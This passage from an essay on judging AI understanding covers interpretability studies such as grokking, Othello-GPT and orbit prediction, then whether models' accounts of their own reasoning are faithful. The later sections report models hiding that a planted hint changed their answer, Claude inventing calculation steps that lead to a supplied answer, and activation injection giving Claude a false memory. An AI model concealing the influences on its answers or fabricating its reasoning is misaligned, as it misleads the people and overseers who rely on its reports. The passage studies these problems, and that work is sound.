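Early in training, the same network answered every training pair correctly but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The network would have scored 100% both before and after the jump on a completely contaminated benchmark, one consisting of the training pairs.

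Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could use two measures to distinguish memorising from calculating. For the first, they kept only the five key frequencies in the output and checked how well the network performed using rotation alone. For the second, they removed those frequencies and checked how well it could still answer the training pairs without rotation.

| Passes through the data | Training pairs | Unseen pairs | Inside the network |
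|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Rises to 100% | Poor | Memorises answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | 100% | Poor | Builds the rotation method |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | 100% | Jumps to nearly 100% | Loses the memorised answers |

In the middle row, performance hardly changed for 8,000 passes on either the training pairs or the unseen ones, yet the network relied more and more on rotation. The internal measures detected a general method before even a test with only new questions could.

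This was partly hindsight, because the measures use the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network. The researchers also had no way to predict when the jump would come. And a tester can tell the early memorising network from the finished one by trying some unseen pairs, which takes much less work than analysing its mechanisms. The internal evidence is most useful when testers can't find questions they trust to be new, or want to know what a model is about to learn.

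The explanation also doesn't automatically apply to other networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers got qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition by changing the training settings. Three years after Nanda's study, researchers were still working out how the rotation features arise from random starting values (*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, 2026). If such a small problem takes this long, a full account of a leading language model is unlikely soon unless AI can do most of the work.

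### Planets without gravity

Good predictions can also come from a poor model of the world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. It predicted almost perfectly on systems it had never seen, with an *R*² (the share of the variation that its predictions explained) above 0.9999.

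Newton explained such orbits with a law of gravity, in which the force *F* between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance *r* between them:

*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ ÷ *r*²

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like this by training it further on examples of the force and then asking it for the force elsewhere. Its answers for our solar system were poor, even though it could predict the orbits. They then trained it on forces from thousands of systems and used software to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not depend on distance. A simpler program given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

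Vafa and colleagues tested only the network's behaviour, by giving it a little information about a new task and watching how it generalised. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the network's internal workings and found a likely cause. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate "word", so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones. Even after training, a probe could recover the coordinates only roughly (*R*² of about 0.86), and without accurate coordinates a network can't easily work out distances, let alone forces.

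When Liu and colleagues used ordinary continuous coordinates and added noise during training, their networks learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done before Newton. When they also limited the input to the most recent positions, the networks developed an internal representation of Newton's forces. Predicting the orbits in the original study did not require discovering gravity, since an ellipse is enough.

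The orbit studies give reason for caution about scores, but they don't show that networks of this type can't learn physical laws. The behavioural test revealed the fault, and the internal analysis suggested how to fix it.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models have some real understanding. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three tiers of it.

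*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does for names, descriptions and pictures.

*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network that learned to continue transcripts of Othello games without being given the board or the rules. A single move in Othello can flip many discs, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Simple probes of the network read nearly the whole board correctly when they looked for squares marked "mine" and "yours", but did poorly with "black" and "white". When researchers altered the network's internal record of a disc, it chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

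*Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them. Here the main example is the network that learned modular addition.

The Othello evidence shows that the network used its record of the board to choose moves, but not that it could use the record for anything else. Vafa and colleagues trained other Othello networks and tested whether they could reconstruct the board. The networks often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. On new tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They seem to have learned little more about the board than they needed to predict moves.

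A pocket calculator follows a general rule for addition, and we don't credit it with understanding, so it may seem odd to put modular addition in the highest tier. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that engineers built the rule into the calculator, whereas the network found its own rule from examples. That is a good reply, and it fits Ned Block's view that a machine with general methods of learning could have its own intelligence. But the network can still only add numbers below 113, and its tier describes how it handles that one subject, not how intelligent it is overall.

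Beckmann and Queloz also cite the ARC puzzles to argue that language models had trouble working out new principles on the spot. The first results on ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, supported this claim: the leading models scored below 1%. By December the best model scored 81% with the standard harness, so these puzzles are no longer good evidence of such a weakness in the newest models.

### Many mechanisms at once

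Finding a good mechanism in a language model isn't enough to tell how the model answers a question, because several mechanisms usually run in parallel, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another responds to Jordan's name and promotes basketball. Claude also uses a mixture of mechanisms to add two numbers.

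Researchers have found a circuit (a group of a model's parts that work together) that handles the logical form of a syllogism correctly. Other mechanisms respond to the content and can override this circuit, so a model may reject a valid argument because its premises are absurd. Failing such a question doesn't prove that the model lacks the logic, just as Piaget's infants may have known about the hidden toy even though they didn't reach for it.

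To separate memory from more general abilities in a whole model, Merullo and colleagues measured how much the average loss rises when different components of the model's weights are changed slightly. Changing a component that matters for many kinds of input raises the average a lot, while changing one that serves only a few special cases barely affects it. Removing the special-purpose components damaged the model's ability to recite text word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but mostly spared its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions when given the relevant text.

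A tester could build a useful measure from this by reporting a benchmark score before and after such a removal. A large drop would suggest that the score depended heavily on memory. But removal can also damage unrelated abilities, so the tester would have to check that it hadn't.

"Does the model reason or memorise?" is a poor question because the same model can do both at once, in proportions that vary from prompt to prompt.

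### Interpretability as evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, propose treating explanations of a model's mechanisms as evaluations. Such explanations could help developers repair known faults, catch bad reasoning behind correct answers and anticipate failures that no test has yet revealed. To be useful for this, an explanation must be falsifiable, so that some experiment could prove it wrong; reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and under different conditions; and predictive, so that they can say in advance how the model will behave in new conditions.

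Lee and colleagues applied these criteria to four families of methods, including concept bottleneck models and attention maps. Concept bottleneck models must base their answers on concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. Attention maps show which earlier words a model draws on as it processes a text.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
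| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three. The table's twelve entries are Lee and colleagues' own judgements, and five of them are "maybe", so the table is more useful as a checklist than as a set of results.

A feature found in one kind of text can fail on another. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a chat model and, using text formatted as conversations, found a feature for refusing requests. The feature didn't carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because models mostly refuse requests in conversation. But someone who labelled the feature "refusal" and relied on it everywhere would have been wrong, and couldn't have learned this from the conversations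 alone.

Several explanations can also fit the same data. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training text mentions only male doctors and no other men. A neuron becomes active whenever the model chooses a masculine word in Spanish. It might represent "doctor", in which case the model is guessing a person's sex from their job, or it might represent "male", in which case it isn't. The training text can't distinguish the two explanations, but sentences about female doctors and male nurses could, because each explanation predicts different activity in the neuron.

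Pfungst tested Clever Hans the same way, except that here the experimenter watches a neuron as well as the answer. This approach also shows that testers who use interpretability still have to think of good questions.

### Reading out beliefs and goals

Even a complete list of a model's active features would not show how those features combine or what attitude the model takes to what it represents. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A model that represents "this group is often denied loans" might believe it, suppose it for the sake of argument or have it as a goal.

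Chalmers therefore wants researchers to identify propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring that something is true. The main challenge is "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and probabilities. Some of these would be currently active and appear in the network's activity, while others would be stored in its weights, just as a person still believes while asleep that Paris is the capital of France.

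The proposal doesn't require deciding first whether machines have minds. Chalmers uses a notion of attitude so broad that it could cover even a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal. This breadth makes the project easier to start, but finding beliefs and goals in a system wouldn't by itself show that the system was intelligent.

A thought log would still help testers a great deal. When a model gives a wrong answer, the log could show whether the model had a false belief, made a bad inference, or knew the answer and deliberately answered wrong. The Othello probes already provide a tiny version of such a log, with an entry for each of the 64 squares. But researchers knew which facts to look for in Othello, and they could check every entry against the real board. Nobody has a list of the facts to look for in a model that can discuss anything,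 and goals are harder to check than the position of a disc.

### How much of a large model can anyone read?

Researchers have also interpreted parts of models much larger than toy networks. Beckmann and Queloz report that Anthropic's researchers identified millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and later traced circuits in Claude 3.5 models for planning poems, making medical diagnoses and refusing unsafe requests. One circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku uses rotation, much as Nanda's network did, to detect when a line of text is about to run out of space. But these circuits explain the models' behavior only on particular prompts or narrow tasks, and the models date from 2024.

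In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that it could widen as models grow. They list incomplete coverage among the problems still open. This matters for measurement because a mechanism that researchers haven't found could determine a model's next answer.

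A failed search is especially weak evidence that a model lacks a representation. If researchers had stopped when simple probes failed to find "black" and "white" in Othello-GPT, they might have concluded that the model did not clearly represent the board. It does, but it represents each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent rather than as black or white.

Complete coverage wouldn't produce a measure of intelligence either. Suppose researchers knew every mechanism in two models. One uses a general method for geometry and memorised answers for chemistry, and the other does the reverse. To say which is more intelligent, researchers would have to decide how much weight to give geometry relative to chemistry, the same problem index makers face when they weight benchmarks. They would also have to decide whether a neat general method is worth more than a hundred rough ones that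 together give better answers. There is no agreed way to make either decision.

### Beating the score

Internal evidence could still be valuable if it predicted behaviour better than scores do, but the results so far are mixed. Nanda's measures detected the rotation method before the network could do well on unseen pairs. Vafa and colleagues used a behavioural test rather than internal evidence. They found that among Othello networks that were all good at choosing legal moves, those that did better on the test also learned new tasks about the board more successfully. In the small pilot mentioned earlier, only the predictions from a model's behaviour, not those from its internal activity, held up on unfamiliar material.

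A fair test would use 100 pairs of models, each pair tied on some benchmark, so that the score gives no clue as to which model is better. An interpretability team would examine both models using only the benchmark's questions, and publish a prediction of which one will do better on a set of new tasks. A rival team with the same time and computing power would make its own predictions from behaviour alone, by rewording the questions, changing the numbers and studying the mistakes. Guessing would be right about 50 times, and to beat it convincingly a team would need about

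50 + 1.96 × √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 60 correct predictions

Comparing the teams with each other matters more than comparing them with guessing. If the interpretability team got 75 right and the behavioural team got 60, testers would have good reason to do the extra work of interpretability. If both got 75, testers could use the simpler behavioural method. The pairs should include recent large models, since success with small networks may not carry over to them. For closed models, developers would have to give the interpretability team access to the weights.

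## Can a model's account of its own reasoning be trusted?

Interpretability takes expert work and a copy of the model's weights, whereas anybody can ask a chatbot to explain itself. Suppose a model answers that 36 + 59 is 95 because 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over. That explanation could be about how addition works, the rule the model applied, or the process that took place inside it. It is correct about addition but could still be false about the model, and testers need different evidence to check that.

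### Defining a rhyme and writing one

Teachers usually assume that a student who can define a haiku can also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that this works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write bad haikus, so one good question can reveal the mistake. A model might misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, and define it perfectly without being able to use it. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

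Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then judged whether examples fitted each concept, wrote new ones, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often the models failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

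| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row gives twice the models' error rate. Guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate to make 1 mean "no better than chance". The models judged almost three quarters of the examples correctly.

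GPT-4o once explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly identified it as not rhyming. To measure how common such contradictions were, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini.

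The rhyme is a convincing failure because a person who could explain ABAB probably wouldn't make that mistake. The overall rates are harder to interpret because no people took the same tests. Some examples were Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled for psychological biases, and a person who could define a bias perfectly might disagree with some of those labels. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But testers can no longer assume that a model that explains a concept well can apply it, so they have to test both.

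### The rule behind a right answer

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Melanie Mitchell, tested whether models get the right answers for the intended reasons. They used the original ConceptARC puzzles, which contain 480 test grids, and gave the grids to OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Each model had to return the finished grid and state its rule in words. The team compared these rules with those given by people who had solved the puzzles as coloured pictures in an earlier study.

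One puzzle shows a row of colours, and the answer is the colour in the middle. The solvers offered these rules:

- A person: select the colour in the middle and output only that colour.
- o3: return the middle element of the list.
- Claude: find the values that appear least often, sort them in ascending order, and return the second smallest.
- Gemini: nearly the same rule as Claude's.

Claude and Gemini both produced the correct grid. Their rule worked because the right colours happened to have the right code numbers. If a new row had the colours 3, 7 and 5, the correct answer would be 7, but Claude's rule would give 5.

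Beger and colleagues sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations with a different pattern, and those that didn't fit them. When four of them sorted the same 192 rules independently, pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average. The results below are for models that could also run code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with the intended rule |
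|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% |

o3 did slightly better than people when scored only on the grids it produced. But it gave an unintended or wrong rule for more than a quarter of its correct grids, compared with about one in eleven for people.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. The figure for people leaves out the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those people had found the intended rule, the figure would be 74%, about the same as for the models. That assumption is surely too pessimistic, but some of them probably hadn't found it. People also never saw the digits, so they couldn't have sorted the colours by number.

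Beger and colleagues have some separate evidence that models depend on the digits. They replaced the digits in the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols such as ? and @, which doesn't change the intended rules. GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but only 63% and 67% with symbols. The model may have been using numerical patterns, or it may just have had more practice with digits. Either way, its score with digits overstated how well it could solve the same puzzles in an unfamiliar form.

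A stated rule is useful only if it relates to the answer, so the team also checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, even if the grid was wrong. With text, the rule matched the grid for 98% of o3's answers, 92% of Claude's and 95% of Gemini's. These results rule out the possibility that the models were attaching plausible sentences to unrelated grids. They don't prove that the models used the rules, because a model could find the grid another way and then write a description that fits.

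The rules that models stated were not very stable either. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the tasks three times, and a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Even if a stated rule describes how a model handled a puzzle once, it may not predict how the model will handle that puzzle again.

The team also gave the models the puzzles as pictures, and their scores collapsed. The next table counts the intended rules across all tasks, including those where the grid was wrong. The figures for pictures are the team's, and those for text follow from its published breakdown. For o3, for example, 72.7% of the correct grids and 9.4% of the wrong ones came with the intended rule:

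0.756 × 0.727 + 0.244 × 0.094 ≈ 57%

| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Pictures: correct grid | Pictures: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |

When the puzzles were shown as pictures, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the grid's size or put an object slightly out of place, which are errors in seeing rather than reasoning. The switch to pictures reduced o3's ability by more than 60% as judged by its grids, but by about 30% as judged by its rules.

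Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate a model's ability with text and underestimate it with pictures. Accuracy underestimated every model's ability with pictures, and it overestimated o3's and Gemini's ability with text, but not Claude's. With text, Claude stated the intended rule about as often as it got the grid right.

### How Claude adds

The ConceptARC team could compare a rule only with the model's output. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers compared an explanation with what happened inside the model. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the answer's approximate size, and the other worked out its last digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

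When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to work out for itself how to do the sum. Nothing in that training would have made its explanation match its method.

The researchers also asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate. Claude sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it among the model's internal steps. When they supplied a possible answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it and invented steps that led to it. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, its written steps did match the internal ones.

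The evidence for the two addition paths is stronger than the evidence that Claude skipped the cosine calculation. The researchers found the two paths, but they only failed to find a cosine calculation, and they say their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. Still, the examples show that Claude's explanations can be accurate for one problem and invented for another, while sounding much the same.

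### Hints that change the answer

Tracing a model's computation takes hours even for a short prompt, so researchers also use a quicker test. They add a hint to a question and check whether the model's account of its reasoning mentions using it. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then again with different hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from a stolen answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 read its written reasoning and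 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The measure of faithfulness was

acknowledged switches ÷ all switches = 7,161 ÷ 10,276 ≈ 70%

The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models weren't reliably more faithful. The rate also depended on the hint, at 79% for the stolen answer key but only 36% for an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

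These percentages depend partly on how they were measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% here, almost twice its earlier result, and Young suggests that blunter hints, an updated model and a looser standard may explain the difference. When Young marked the same reasoning again by counting certain key phrases as an acknowledgement, the overall rate rose to 83%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 68% to 99%. Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer, so some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, and in those cases the model would have been right not to mention it.

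Users may see even less than the judge did. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the models' private reasoning traces but only 29% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that omitting a hint doesn't make an account false. Any account in words has to leave out most of what a network does, so it may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes. In their tests, three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where they switched answers. But replacing all of that reasoning with three dots often changed the answer, so the text had contributed to the answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

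They also gave the models more attempts. One small model, told of a professor's opinion, mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that its other accounts were merely incomplete, but simple arithmetic can produce the same figure. If a model mentioned the hint only 13% of the time, with each attempt independent, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be

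1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%

So the result shows that the model could mention the hint, but it tells us little about the accounts that left the hint out. An incomplete account is different from a false one, but that difference doesn't help someone who wants to know why an answer changed. If a doctor gives three good reasons for recommending a drug but doesn't mention a payment from the manufacturer, all three may be true, but the patient still doesn't know the most important reason.

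### A planted thought

With a hint, researchers know what went into the prompt. They can have even more control by planting something directly in the network and asking the model whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes how this worked with Anthropic's Claude models:

1. Record the network's activity just before it answers a request to talk about a word, such as "dust".
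2. Subtract the average activity for many other words, which leaves a pattern specific to dust.
3. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the dust pattern to one layer of the network while the model replies.

To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed a thought, identify the concept, and report noticing it before writing the word. Without the last condition, a model could read "dust" in its own reply and work out what had happened.

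Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength of injection. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one, so lucky guessing can't explain its successes. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In some failed trials, the injected concept still seemed to affect its answer. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

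In another experiment, the researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply as if Claude had written it. When asked whether it had meant to write the word, Claude called it an accident. But if the researchers had also planted the pattern for "bread" in the network's earlier activity, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude's account therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. The result also means that somebody with access to the network can give Claude a false memory of what it meant to say.

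In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that a model could pass the detection test by detecting something odd without identifying that the oddity is inside the model. To test this, they added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered the network. A model that can identify the source of the disturbance should report an injection only when there is one. Four open models often reported injections in both cases, even when instructed to distinguish between them.

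Lindsey's Claude models, which weren't available for this test, might have done better. Lindsey also concedes that the experiments don't directly show that Claude represents its own thoughts as thoughts. For now, the results are good evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state, but not that the model generally monitors itself.

A denial isn't conclusive either, because a model may detect an injection but report it only when prompted differently. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied any injection, although signs of detection were visible inside the network and faded in the last layers. When the model was first given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

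### Teaching a model to describe itself

Claude's false story about addition may come from copying human explanations. If so, developers could instead train models on correct explanations of their own workings. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, using interpretability to produce the correct answers. They trained models to answer three kinds of question: what an internal feature responds to, how the output would change if researchers replaced part of the network's activity, and how the answer would change without some part of the prompt. The third kind could apply directly to hints, since the model has to say whether its answer would change if the hint were removed.

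For the questions about features, another language model scored each description by comparing it with the one in the answer key. The table shows these scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Who described Llama-3.1-8B's features | Average mark |
|---|---|
| A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 76 |
| A trained copy of Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77 |
| A trained copy of the much larger Llama-3.1-70B | 74 |
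| A trained copy of Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70 |
| The description of the most similar known feature | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without the training | 40 |

Training clearly helped, and a different model did worse even when it was larger. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But a closely related model did just as well, so the advantage seems to come from similar construction rather than from being the same model. Training also changed the copy, so it describes the original Llama rather than itself. The reference answers came from automated interpretability, so a high score means agreement with another imperfect method.

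A related problem is that a model may learn to guess its internal signals from the prompt without consulting them. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) tries to prevent this with *interventional training*, which changes the signals during training so that guessing from the prompt gives the wrong answer. Researchers could score the model's reports against the true values, such as how active a particular neuron was. The skill carried over to new positions in a text, but not to neurons or layers that hadn't featured in the training. A model trained this way can report some of its internal signals, but nobody has shown that it can use them to explain why it gave an answer.

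### People make up reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged the idea that people know why they do what they do. Singh and colleagues cite their work as evidence that people often make up explanations for their own behaviour. For example, a shopper might choose a jar of jam because it was at eye level, but sincerely believe they chose it for its quality. People also misjudge how well they have memorised something, because they go by how familiar it feels.

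It would therefore be unfair to call a model unintelligent because it can't describe its own processing. People can't say how they recognise a face, and a child who has just learned to add can't say what their neurons did. Claude's account of carrying the 1 didn't match how it computed the sum, but its answer was right, and so was its explanation of how to add.

The comparison with people is a reason to check both kinds of account, but it doesn't make models' accounts any more trustworthy. We have a lifetime's experience of when to believe other people's explanations, and we know that someone who states a rule clearly can usually follow it. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models can state a rule clearly and still fail to follow it.

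Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Deutsch's test, in which a machine tells the story of its discovery, because other people can check the story's claims about the subject. The machine may also explain why it chose the problem, but Nisbett and Wilson's work gives us reason to doubt such explanations even when people give them.

### When an account counts as evidence

A tester can check whether a model follows its stated rule by using that rule to predict the model's next answer. To test Claude's rule for the row of colours, a tester could give Claude the new row 3, 7, 5, where the intended answer is 7 but the stated rule gives 5. If Claude answers 5, the answer is wrong but its account was probably accurate. If it answers 7, it has solved the puzzle but probably wasn't using the rule it stated. An ordinary benchmark would record only whether the answer was right.

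One row isn't enough, because models' rules vary from run to run. A tester could collect a model's stated rules for 100 puzzles and ask people to apply each rule to new grids without seeing the model's answers. The tester would then count how often their predictions match those answers. The stated rule and the intended rule should give different answers on the new grids. Otherwise, a model that solved the puzzles correctly would seem honest even if it hadn't used the rule it stated.

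The same approach works for hints. To check a model's claim that a professor's opinion made no difference, the tester can ask the question several times with the opinion and several times without it, then compare the answers. Behaviour is often not enough to check a claim about the model's internal process, because carrying the 1 and combining an estimate with a last digit both give 95. The two methods might produce different mistakes on harder sums, and a tester could look for those. Otherwise, somebody has to examine the network's internal computations, as Anthropic's researchers did.
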